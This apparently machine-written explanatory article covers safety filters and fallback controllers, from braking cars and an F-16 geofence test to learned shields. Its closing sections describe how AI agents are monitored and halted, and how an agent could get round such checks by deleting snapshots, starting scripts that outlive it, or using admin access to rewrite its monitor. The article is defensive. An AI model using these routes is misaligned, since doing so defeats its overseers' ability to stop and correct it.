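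The risk stops accumulating once the system reaches the invariant set. If a decision module used these states as its R, the risk would keep accumulating, because each time the module accepts the advanced controller's action, the system can return to a state with a 2 percent risk. The 98 percent applies to a single recovery, and an advanced controller could force thousands of recoveries.

### Probability bounds for a stated time

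A designer who cannot prove safety forever can still bound the risk for a given operating time. The usual tool is a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value. Let g be a nonnegative function of the state, and suppose that at any state x where g(x) is below some level L, the expected next value of g is at most g(x). Tkachev and Abate use a local form of Doob's inequality, which implies that a system starting from x has probability at most g(x)/L of ever reaching a state where g is at least L. In their example with μ = σ = 0.5, the expected value of x² halves at every step, so a system that starts at 0.1 leaves [−1, 1] with probability at most 0.01 over all time.

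With constant added noise, g cannot keep falling on average near the centre. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of reaching L within n steps is at most

(g(x) + cn)/L.

Wu and colleagues describe conditions of this kind as standard for finite horizons. The bound grows with time, and how tight it is depends greatly on the choice of g. For example, if the scalar system's disturbance is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the backup starts at x = 0, then g = x² gives c = 0.04, and the bound on the probability of leaving [−4, 4] reaches 100 percent after 400 steps, or 40 seconds. With g = x⁸, c is about 0.00027 and L is 65,536, so the bound is 0.015 percent for an hour and 1.5 percent for 100 hours. Whichever g is used, the system is certain to leave the interval eventually.

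### Noise in continuous time

A claim of certain safety under unbounded noise needs careful checking. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) contains a theorem for systems driven by Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of normally distributed noise. It uses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. According to the theorem, the system stays safe forever with probability one if the controller always keeps the average rate of change of h at or above −h. A condition of this kind is enough for safety when there is no noise.

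*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a simple example. Let x be Brownian motion with no control, let the safe states be x ≥ 0, and let h = x. The average rate of change of h is zero, which is never below −h in the safe states, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion can move in either direction. Starting from 1, it has about a 32 percent chance of reaching zero within one unit of time and a 92 percent chance within a hundred.

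The mistake was in an induction that divided time into intervals at the moments when h crossed a certain level, and showed that the required inequality carried over from each interval to the next. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely often, so the intervals all shrink to the same moment and the induction can't extend the inequality beyond it. Control periods of fixed length avoid this problem. So and colleagues cite five later works that had relied on the theorem.

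They also prove a corrected version. Let μ be the average rate of change of h and σ the strength of the noise in h. If the system starts strictly inside the safe set and the controller always ensures

μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²α(h)

for some increasing function α with α(0) = 0, then at every later time the system is safe with probability one. The new term σ²/h grows without limit near the edge. If σ is 1, the controller must push h upwards at a rate of nearly 10 when h is 0.1, and nearly 100 when h is 0.01. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the control inputs need to be unbounded at the edge.

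Even unlimited force is not enough if it grows too slowly near the edge. So and colleagues consider a push with μ/σ² = γ/hᵖ, where γ is positive. If p is less than 1 and the noise does not fade out, h reaches zero with positive probability. It never does if p is greater than 1, or if p equals 1 and γ is at least ½. Real actuators have limits, so no controller can meet the corrected condition where the noise stays strong up to the edge. The car's brakes can't exceed 5 m/s² however close the wall is, so under such noise the car's designer can offer only a probability of staying safe for a stated time.

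## Errors in the model, the sensors and the timing

The disturbance bound covers unexpected effects up to a size the designer has specified. The proof also treats other quantities as known, such as how hard the brakes grip, where the car is and when the backup takes over. If one of these is wrong, the car can crash even if every step of the induction is correct.

### The same error in the check and the backup

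The car's model sets full braking at 5 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the decision module still accepts an action that leaves the car 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and full braking from there ends in a collision at 8.9 m/s. Because the model overestimates the braking, the module lets the car get too close to the wall, and by then braking is the only option left. A second copy of the module wouldn't help because it would accept the same action, and a simulator built from the same model would show the car stopping in time.

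An error in the other direction keeps the car safe but restricts it more than necessary. If the brakes can actually deliver 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the module intervenes nearly 7 m too early.

The model of the backup needs to be the most accurate, because the module relies on it for the longest time. Suppose the true acceleration differs from the model's by 0.5 m/s². Over the half second of an accepted action, this changes the car's position by 6 cm and its speed by 0.25 m/s, which together use up about 1 m of margin. The same error during the emergency stop adds 4.4 m to the stopping distance.

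### Wrong readings and late commands

Suppose the distance sensor can be wrong by 1 m and the speed sensor by 0.5 m/s. When they read 40 m and 20 m/s, the car may be 39 m from the wall and moving at 20.5 m/s, in which case it hits the wall at 5.5 m/s despite full braking. The module has to test the worst state that fits the readings, so at a reading of 20 m/s it needs a distance reading of at least 20.5²/10 + 1, or about 43 m.

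Full braking needs no measurements, but many backups rely on them, and the proof that B is invariant must then account for measurement error. In the scalar example, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, suppose the backup's measurement of x can be off by up to 0.1. Its correction of −1.2x can then be off by up to 0.12, and the half-width of the smallest invariant interval grows from 0.2 to 0.32. The largest half-width is still 4, because near the edge the backup applies full force whatever the reading. But a reading of 3.95 no longer guarantees that the state is inside the interval, since x could be as high as 4.05.

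Delays use up distance, as the late takeover showed, and at 20 m/s a half-second delay uses up 10 m. Old readings have a similar effect, since a distance measured a tenth of a second ago is already 2 m too long. The module can correct for a known delay by simulating the commands it has sent since the measurement. For an unknown delay, it needs an upper limit on the delay and a margin.

| Allowance at a reading of 20 m/s | Distance reading needed to stop |
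|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Sensor errors of 1 m and 0.5 m/s | 43 m |
| Braking of only 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| Takeover half a second late, while coasting | 50 m |
| All three | 63.8 m |

It is easy to prove that these margins are sufficient if the bounds they rely on are correct. A margin that assumes a car can brake at 4 m/s² on a wet road, for example, does not guarantee safety on ice, where the car cannot brake that hard.

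### Fourteen tests on an F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a fallback that uses a deliberately crude model. Their system, Guardrails, supervised a human pilot over five flights in September 2024 in the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. They worked with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, and to their knowledge this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

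The model has eight state variables: three angles for the aircraft's orientation, three coordinates for its position, its roll rate and its load factor (the force the pilot feels, in multiples of normal weight, or g). The model treats the aircraft as a point that always moves in the direction its nose is pointing. Roll rate and load factor approach their commanded values smoothly, without overshooting. The model leaves out wind, and it has no equation for airspeed because Guardrails did not control airspeed in these tests.

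Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

Here h is the margin used in backup control barrier functions, which is zero on the edge of R. Far from every limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and only the backup acts. The constant β sets how early the backup begins to have a noticeable effect. For the car with β = 0.1 per metre, if the proposed action is to coast, the mixture would brake at 0.7 m/s² with a margin of 20 m, 1.8 m/s² with 10 m, and 5 m/s² with 0 m.

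The proof is that on the edge of R the system applies the backup's command, which keeps the state in R. The formula also needs no sensitivity matrix, so Guardrails integrates the eight equations for the path instead of 72.

The proof assumes the mixture changes continuously, but a computer holds each command for a time. Suppose the car has a margin of 1 m at 20 m/s and the advanced controller proposes accelerating at 2 m/s². The mixture then commands braking at 4.3 m/s². If the car holds that command for half a second, it loses 1.26 m of margin and leaves R. Holding each command for less time reduces this error, but the designer still has to allow for it.

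The backup was a level turn through 180 degrees, to the left or the right, whichever was shorter. It turned the aircraft away from a forbidden area at constant altitude, which also kept it between a floor and a ceiling. A level turn at airspeed V and bank angle φ has a radius of V²/(g tan φ) and needs a load factor of 1/cos φ.

Guardrails completed all 14 test points while the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. Near the limits the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth.

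In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary around forbidden airspace. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence, and for about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the fence without success. Later tests combined the fence with an altitude floor and a limit of 4 g. In one of them, Guardrails banked the jet to 75 degrees, and a level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g. The last test the article describes lasted ten minutes. The pilot repeatedly tried to break through, but the altitude and geofence limits held throughout.

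When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails cut the command to 4 g, but the measured load factor briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. In the model, the load factor approaches its command without overshooting, so keeping the command within the limit keeps the load factor within it too. The real actuators were more complicated and did overshoot. Singletary and colleagues suggest leaving a margin below the limit or modelling the actuators better.

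The error probably showed up in the load factor because Guardrails left no margin there, setting the limit on the command equal to the limit on the load itself. Guardrails did leave a margin at the altitude floor, where it began to act well before the aircraft reached the limit. Singletary and colleagues list this caution among its shortcomings, but it also left room for modelling errors.

### What "for ever" means without wind or airspeed

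In the model, an aircraft that completes the turn stays safe because it then flies level, away from the fence, at a constant speed, forever. A real turn may need more room than the model predicts because of wind or extra airspeed. If the aircraft flies at 200 m/s and the backup banks it to 60 degrees, the turn radius is about 2,350 m, and the aircraft takes about 18 seconds to turn far enough to stop approaching the fence. A wind of 20 m/s towards the fence would carry it about 380 m further than the model predicts. Ten percent more airspeed would make the radius 21 percent larger.

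Losing speed can be worse, because the greatest lift a wing can produce is proportional to the square of its airspeed. An aircraft that has lost 30 percent of its speed can pull only about half as many g, so it may be unable to hold its altitude in a 75-degree bank even though the model still predicts a level turn. Singletary and colleagues mention rapid losses of speed in some of the tests and propose preventing them by limiting pitch and the angle between the nose and the airflow.

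The article's example of B also constrains only the heading, so an aircraft is in B once it has turned round. To keep the aircraft within its limits from then on, the backup would also have to manage the throttle, and the proof would have to cover a stated range of winds. Even then, the aircraft would eventually run out of fuel. The flights are good evidence that a recovery lasting tens of seconds works in ordinary conditions and that a hostile pilot cannot easily defeat it, but they are little evidence that the aircraft would stay safe indefinitely.

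### When a simplified model is good enough

Singletary and colleagues defend their model by pointing to theoretical work in which safety for a simplified model carries over to the full system. Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, prove a result of this kind. They divide the system into a slow part, such as a robot arm's motion, and a fast part, such as the currents in its motors. In the simplified model, the fast part settles instantly. A safety certificate for that model carries over under four main conditions:

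- The safety rules concern only the slow variables.
- If the slow variables stood still, the fast ones would converge exponentially to an equilibrium.
- In the simplified model, the controller satisfies the barrier condition with a fixed amount to spare.
- The fast part is fast enough compared with the slow part.

The certified set also limits how far the fast variables may be from equilibrium. It grows as the fast part speeds up, because a shorter lag needs a smaller margin. For example, if the car's braking force builds up gradually with a time constant of 0.1 s, the car needs about 42 m to stop from 20 m/s. With a time constant of 0.01 s, it needs 40.2 m.

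A theorem like this suits the F-16's altitude and geofence limits, because altitude and position change slowly compared with the actuators. It doesn't suit the load factor, which is one of the fast variables. It also doesn't justify leaving out wind and airspeed, because neither settles quickly to a value given by the model.

### Learning the error during operation

A fixed margin must always cover the worst combination of car and road. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, let the margin shrink as estimates of the machine's properties improve. The designer gives a range for each unknown quantity, such as mass or drag. While the machine runs, an estimator provides a current estimate of each quantity and a guaranteed bound on its error. The filter simulates the recovery with the current estimates and requires enough extra clearance to cover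 every value within the bounds.

In one simulation, a quadrotor had to reach a point near a wall without flying too low or tilting too far. It was about 59 percent heavier than the nominal model, and five other quantities were also uncertain. A standard backup filter using the nominal model intervened too late and let the quadrotor drop below its minimum height. An adaptive backup filter kept it within all the limits.

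The extra clearance can become very large over a long recovery, because the general formula allows for exponential error growth. If the uncertain parameters disturb the motion by up to 0.1 m/s, and errors can grow at a rate of 1 per second, the bound is 0.17 m after one second and 14.7 m after five. Daş and colleagues note that designers can tighten the bound when they know the backup makes errors shrink.

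The induction also needs care, because the backup keeps the system in R but may not keep it in the smaller set that the filter uses after subtracting the extra clearance. The optimisation program can then have no solution. The machine can still switch to the backup policy, because the true state is in R. This works only if the backup keeps B invariant for every value in the designer's ranges.

The method also assumes that the unknown quantities are constant. This is reasonable for the mass of a quadrotor with a fixed load, but much less so for the grip of a road. Data from braking on dry asphalt doesn't show how much grip a car will have on ice around the next bend. And data collected while the car only coasts doesn't narrow the bound on how hard it can brake.

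### Obstacles that the sensors cannot see

A parked lorry may hide a pedestrian from an approaching car. If the car's sensors can detect the pedestrian only from 5 m away, the car must be travelling at no more than about 7 m/s at that point to stop in time. A check that covers only visible obstacles would let the car arrive there at 20 m/s.

*OcclusionCBF*, by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), builds this caution into the predicted recovery. The filter takes every region where an unseen obstacle could be and enlarges it by the obstacle's maximum possible speed times the elapsed time, plus an allowance for the size of the robot and the obstacle. The recovery must avoid all these growing regions. In randomised tests against five other methods, the filter had the highest success rate at every obstacle density, and each decision took milliseconds.

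Stopping is no longer enough to reach B, because a region that keeps growing will eventually cover a robot that stands still. Between observations, the robot must be able to retreat at least as fast as the region expands. New observations usually solve this problem by showing that much of the region is empty, but they can also reveal a new blind spot. The software must therefore certify the robot's current state again after each update, and the proof does not guarantee that the state will pass. The speed limit on hidden obstacles is also an assumption, and a cyclist can exceed a limit chosen for pedestrians.

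### Comparing the model with what happens

The remedies so far require the designer to know how large the errors can be. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead checks the model itself while the machine runs, by testing whether any run of the verified model could lead from one measurement to the next. A theorem prover turns this test into inequalities in advance, so at run time the computer only has to put in the numbers. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies the method to robots.

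Their main example is a water tank with maximum level m. The controller acts at least every ε seconds and may choose any net inflow f, in units of level per second, from −1 up to (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level. The model predicts a level of x + ft after t seconds. Suppose m is 10, x is 9 and ε is 2 s, so f may be at most 0.5. The controller chooses 0.5, and two seconds later the sensor reads 10.4. The monitor correctly reports that the change is inconsistent with the model, but the tank has already overflowed.

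Mitsch and Platzer therefore use three monitors. The *model monitor* makes the comparison just described. The *controller monitor*, like the decision module, checks each proposed action against the verified rules before it reaches the actuators. The *prediction monitor* checks whether the proposed action would still be safe if reality departed from the model by a stated amount. For example, if the true inflow can exceed the chosen one by 0.2, the prediction monitor accepts at most 0.3, and the tank stays within its limit. They point out that no guarantee is possible without some bound on the departure.

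Detection also comes too late for the car on the wet road. After half a second of full braking from 40 m and 20 m/s, the model predicts a distance of 30.6 m and a speed of 17.5 m/s, but the actual values are 30.5 m and 18 m/s. A good monitor detects the difference at once, but the car now needs 40.5 m to stop and is already braking fully, which is the only response available. An earlier alarm was impossible because the model was wrong only about braking, and until then the car had been coasting, exactly as the model predicted.

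*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) makes the same distinction between software and physics. A computer can discard a bad command before it reaches the actuators, but it cannot undo a movement. The paper also extends the monitors to uncertain sensors, where a slow drift can go unnoticed. If each reading may be wrong by Δ, a monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one can miss a total deviation from the model of up to 2Δ(n + 1) after n steps. For a speed sensor with an error of 0.5 m/s, that is 11 m/s after ten steps.

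Keeping a running estimate catches drift earlier than comparing only neighbouring readings. Suppose a car should be coasting at constant speed, and a sensor accurate to within 0.5 m/s reads 20.4, 19.9 and 19.3 m/s. Each neighbouring pair is consistent with a constant speed. But the first reading means the speed is at least 19.9 m/s, and the last means it is at most 19.8 m/s, so the three together do not fit the model.

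The safety guarantee assumes that the sensors stay within their stated error, which is not true of a camera system that mistakes a lorry for the sky. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that prepares for such faults by computing a fallback plan alongside the normal one, with the same first command in both. If a monitor detects a perception fault one step later, the machine can follow the rest of the fallback plan to a safe recovery set. The method's guarantee holds only if the monitor never misses a fault.

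Monitors can also raise too many alarms. Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that effects missing from the model made it hard for a vehicle to satisfy the monitors all the time. If each small violation slows the vehicle down, it drives badly. They used only the controller monitor, treated the model as accurate within a tolerance, and let the vehicle violate the long-term condition as long as a short prediction showed no collision. In a racing simulator, their car followed its path safely. But a short prediction that doesn't end in an invariant set can't guarantee safety afterwards. Their recovery method also finds a suitable state by sampling, so it is likely to succeed but not certain to.

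### Faults in the trusted parts

A correct decision module cannot protect a machine if the computer stops running it. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues point out in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. The guarantee requires the decision module and the backup to run in every control period, and both usually depend on an unverified operating system.

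Suppose the module has just let the car accelerate at 2 m/s², and the car is now 44.1 m from the wall, moving at 21 m/s with zero margin. If the operating system then freezes for half a second with the last command still in force, the car reaches 22 m/s with 33.35 m left. Even if the brakes then work perfectly, it hits the wall at 12.3 m/s.

Abdi and colleagues respond by restarting the computer, which many small embedded systems can do very quickly. In each period, the backup runs first and leaves its command ready for the actuators. The advanced controller runs next, and its command replaces the backup's only if it passes the decision module's check, so a crash partway through leaves the backup's command in place. A separate hardware timer, called a watchdog, restarts the computer unless a small monitoring program confirms that the critical tasks have finished on time. The computer then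 reloads its software from read-only memory and reruns any unfinished tasks.

The computer needs enough spare time to restart and repeat interrupted work. Abdi and colleagues give the example of three tasks, which need 1 unit of computing time in every 3, 2 in every 8, and 4 in every 22. Normally they all meet their deadlines. But a restart just before time 10 forces all three to repeat work, so the longest task misses its deadline at time 22, even if the restart itself takes no time.

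Abdi and colleagues assume that a fault can stop the backup or the decision module from producing an output but cannot make it produce a wrong one, and that faults never alter the sensor readings. They also assume a minimum time between faults. A bug triggered by a particular sensor reading may break that last assumption, because the reading can still be present when the computer restarts and trigger the bug again.

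## Learned models and AI agents

In a Simplex design, the theorem already covers a neural network that proposes actions. But if the network predicts what an action will do, the decision module relies on that prediction, and a wrong one can let an unrecoverable action through.

### A learned controller and a known model

The guarantee holds even if the controller keeps changing while the machine runs. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the neural controller whenever the backup is in charge. At each step, the software simulates what the network's action would have done and adds the result to the training data. An action that would have led out of R gets a large penalty, even though the machine never carries it out. In one version, the network regains control when a simulation shows that its next several actions would all pass the check.

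The penalties greatly reduce how often the backup has to step in. Phan and colleagues trained controllers for an inverted pendulum with two methods. One trained the network on the backup's action whenever that action replaced an unrecoverable one. The other trained the network on its own unrecoverable action, with the penalty attached. After a million training steps, they tested each network from 1,000 random starting states. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every test run, while those trained with penalties never did. A correct check would have kept the pendulum safe in both cases, but a controller trained only on corrected actions may never learn to avoid unrecoverable ones.

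### Learned dynamics in the check

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) deals with systems whose dynamics f are unknown. It replaces f with *Gaussian processes*, functions fitted to data from the shielded agent's own runs. They return a variance with each prediction, which is large where data are scarce.

Goodall's definition of a recoverable state includes the proposed action. A state is recoverable if the learned controller can act for one step and the backup can then act for the rest of an N-step horizon, while the system stays in A throughout and is in B at some point. Since disturbances and sensor noise are random, he calls a state *ε-recoverable* if these conditions hold with probability at least 1 − ε.

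As worded, the definition counts the starting moment as a visit to B. A system that starts in B would qualify even if the learned action took it out of B permanently, as long as it stayed safe for N steps. The algorithm prevents this by requiring the last predicted state to be in B.

The module starts with a normal distribution around the sensor reading and passes it through the Gaussian processes. It approximates the result by another normal distribution with the same mean and covariance, and repeats this for each step of the recovery. Each distribution gives an ellipsoid that should contain nearly all possible states. The module accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies in A and the last one lies in B. For a cart-pole with a 20-step recovery, this check took 1.7 seconds, compared with 36 seconds for one using 5,000 random samples. Both are too slow to balance a real pole.

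Goodall assumes that the designer already has a linear backup policy and a set B that the policy keeps invariant, so neither is learned. For the cart-pole, both came from the simulator's true equations. A designer who did not know the dynamics would need another way to get the policy and the set.

### How long an epsilon-safe guarantee lasts

A policy is *ε-safe* if, from every permitted starting state, the whole run stays in A with probability at least 1 − ε. Goodall's theorem allows a small risk ε_t that the action accepted at step t is not recoverable. If the system starts in B, the policy is ε-safe for T steps, where ε is the sum of these risks. The proof uses the same induction as before, but adds each step's risk to the total.

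With a risk of one in 10,000 per step and ten decisions a second, the bound runs out quickly:

| Steps | Time | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 s | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100 s | 90% |
| 10,000 | 17 min | 0% |

(Goodall's table of results cites a risk of one in 100,000, but most of the bounds in it match one in 10,000.)

He notes that the allowed risk can shrink over time so that its sum stays finite, which would give a bound for all time. With his suggested sequence and a total of 1 percent, the allowed risk after an hour is less than one in a trillion. The ellipsoids need to be only about twice as wide as before, because the tails of a normal distribution fall off steeply. But the model would have to be accurate for events far rarer than any in its data. The ellipsoids would also keep growing, and once they no longer fitted in B, the module would reject every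 action.

Even the short-term bound is weaker than it looks. Goodall sets the size of the ellipsoids at 3.82 standard deviations, using the formula for a single variable. In the cart-pole's four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size contains the state with 99.4 percent probability, not 99.99 percent. The chance of crossing any one safety limit at any one step is about 0.007 percent, but the cart-pole has four limits and the default recovery lasts 20 steps. Adding these risks, as the theorem does across steps, gives about 0.5 percent per check. Over 200 checks the total reaches about 100 percent, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

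The theorem also assumes that the true distributions are close to normal. Goodall tested this with 5,000 samples per step, and in the obstacle-avoidance tasks the samples failed at every step from the twelfth to the twentieth. With that many samples, the test detects even small departures from normality, so the approximation may be fine for typical states, but a safety bound depends on the tails of the distributions.

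### What the shield did in simulation

The experiments went much better than expected from the bound. Goodall trained agents on ten simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. At the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every recorded run. Two methods that only penalise violations during learning were less reliable, and one of them scored zero for safety on four tasks. Model predictive shielding and its dynamic version also had perfect safety scores, but Goodall gave them the exact dynamics and tested them without disturbances or sensor noise.

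These scores describe the end of training. Temporary safety violations occurred early in training, while the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated. This is a serious drawback for a method meant to let a real machine learn safely, since the machine has the least data when it starts.

The obstacle tasks show how easy it is to omit an invariance proof. The backup brings a moving point to a halt, and Goodall treats this as enough. But the backup corrects only speed, not position, and the simulated disturbances keep changing the speed. Over a 200-step run, a steady disturbance at the stated limit would push the "stopped" point at least 2.5 units in a field 4 units wide. The set of stopping places is therefore not robustly invariant. Random disturbances mostly cancel out, so short runs are unlikely to reveal the problem.

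The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 measured variables. The shield kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps, but it overrode the learned controller at every step. Goodall had estimated B from 256 random simulations for each candidate size, which is not a proof, and the resulting set was tiny. He concludes that finding large enough invariant sets for such systems remains an open problem.

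### Dialogue as a control problem

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposes applying the same kind of filter to conversations. In its example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. If the chatbot tells the child to put a bowl in the microwave, nothing bad has happened yet, but the child may choose a metal one. A safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

In a safety filter for a chatbot, the action is what the chatbot says, the disturbance is what the person does, and the state is the AI's internal representation of the conversation and the world. A designer limits the disturbance by stating which human actions are plausible in each state, for instance by assuming that people don't knowingly hurt themselves. The filter's monitor acts as the decision module, and the fallback policy only tries to avoid harm.

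Bajcsy and Fisac prove their theorem by the usual induction. If the fallback can keep the system safe from its starting state, and the monitor judges this correctly, the filtered system stays safe for any task policy and any human behaviour within the stated limits. However, "safe" here means that the AI never enters a state in which it *assesses* that a failure may have occurred. The theorem can therefore hold even if a chatbot hurts someone without detecting it. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish this inferred failure set from the true one, and acknowledge that a chatbot may not notice psychological harm.

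The paper's equation for the best possible filter also averages over what the AI might observe next. Suppose a reply leads to a safety margin of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average is 0.8, so the reply passes, but one time in ten the conversation reaches a state from which no fallback can keep it safe. The induction holds only if the equation uses the margin for the worst possible observation instead of the average.

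Bajcsy and Fisac ran no experiment with the filter, but they showed GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, a version of the popcorn conversation and asked whether the user might have been harmed. GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam might build up under the plate covering it. This is some evidence that a language model can recognise a dangerous conversation. The filter's monitor has a harder task because it must predict whether a later reply could still prevent the harm, and the child may have stopped reading by then.

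### An agent with a database

Software agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, seem like easier cases because computers can undo many actions. For example, if an agent edits a company's database, the backup policy could be to stop the agent and restore the last snapshot.

The designer first has to choose the admissible set A. It must include states with temporary database errors, because if the rule forbids any error, restoring a snapshot comes too late to prevent a violation. For example, the rule could require only that the company can always get its records back. B could then be the states in which the agent has no access and an intact snapshot exists.

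The decision module can now judge each action by whether the recovery would still work:

| Proposed action | Effect on the recovery | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | The snapshot restores it | accept |
| Delete the snapshot | Nothing is left to restore | reject |
| Set snapshots to expire after an hour | B stops being invariant | reject |
| Start a script that runs after the agent stops | The script may damage the restored data | reject, unless the backup also stops scripts |

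The module can safely accept the deletion of a table, but the change to an expiry date could ruin the recovery. A filter that checked only for dangerous-sounding commands might block the deletion and allow the change.

The state also has to include everything that reads the database. If the agent changes the prices in an online shop and a billing program charges customers before anyone notices, restoring the snapshot corrects the prices but doesn't refund the customers. Restoring also erases the work other people have done since the snapshot was taken, so an hour-old snapshot loses an hour of genuine orders. The agent can avoid both problems by working on a separate copy.

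Several of the theorem's other premises also apply here. Before the agent starts, someone must test that the snapshot can be restored, because the system has to begin in R. The agent must also be able to act only through proposals that the module checks. An agent with an administrator's password could bypass the module and delete the snapshot, or rewrite the module itself.

### Emails and the time it takes to stop

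Now the same agent sends emails, and the rule is that no confidential file may leave the company. Stopping the agent prevents further emails but cannot retrieve one that has arrived. The stopped state works as B if nothing confidential has gone out. After a leak, no action can return the system to B, so the module must recognise every confidential email before the agent sends it. That judgement is the hard part, and having a fallback does not make it easier.

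If the mail server instead holds each message for two minutes, the system can recover by stopping the agent and deleting the queued messages. The delay must be longer than the time needed to notice the problem and stop the agent.

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a figure for the second part. It describes a central system that tracks the model workloads in OpenAI's research infrastructure and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which then refuses the job's next request for model output. The delay comes from a cache in the authorisation step, and OpenAI is working to remove it.

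Everything the agent can do in the time it takes to detect the problem, and in those 35 seconds, must be recoverable. If detection takes a minute and the agent sends an email every two seconds, it sends about 47 emails before it stops. A queue that holds each email for two minutes would catch them all, while a 30-second queue would let most of them through.

Refusing further model output does not by itself stop a script that the agent has already started or a payment that a bank is processing. A complete backup policy must also handle these processes, or the check must prevent the agent from starting them.

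Control Room does meet the takeover premise in one respect, because model output stops if Control Room fails, just as a Simplex module hands control to the backup when a check runs out of time. Stopping on failure makes sense if stopping is safe. Stopping a training run usually wastes only time and money, but an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two systems may leave the records in neither. Databases solve part of this problem with transactions, which either finish completely or have no effect.

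### Is any model of the world good enough?

Supporters of this approach repeat the usual argument for Simplex, that a simple fallback is much easier to verify than a capable controller. Restoring a snapshot, for example, takes only a short program with well-defined effects. Bajcsy and Fisac add that the assurances could improve as AI advances, because better models would predict people's behaviour better.

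Sceptics reply that the proof needs a model of everything the agent can affect, and that nobody has such a model for open-ended tasks. If the disturbance set W includes every way a reader might misunderstand a chatbot, R may be empty, in which case the chatbot can say nothing. The designer can leave out the strange cases, but then the guarantee does not cover them. Bajcsy and Fisac themselves expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, and warn that these still allow rare disasters.

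Recent experience partly supports the sceptics. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form with new evaluations and monitoring of whole sequences of actions. Unexpected behaviour defeats a Simplex design only if the agent finds a route that is missing from the design's model of the agent's surroundings. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

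The sceptics are probably right about conversation, where both the harm and the person's response are hard to define. Their objection is weaker for a database, because engineers can change an agent's surroundings to fit the model. They can give the agent a copy of the data, no network connection and a snapshot it cannot access, whereas they cannot make every road grip as well as a car's model assumes. This limits the agent to work it can do inside the copy. Someone still has to decide when to release the results, and restoring the snapshot cannot undo their effects outside the copy.
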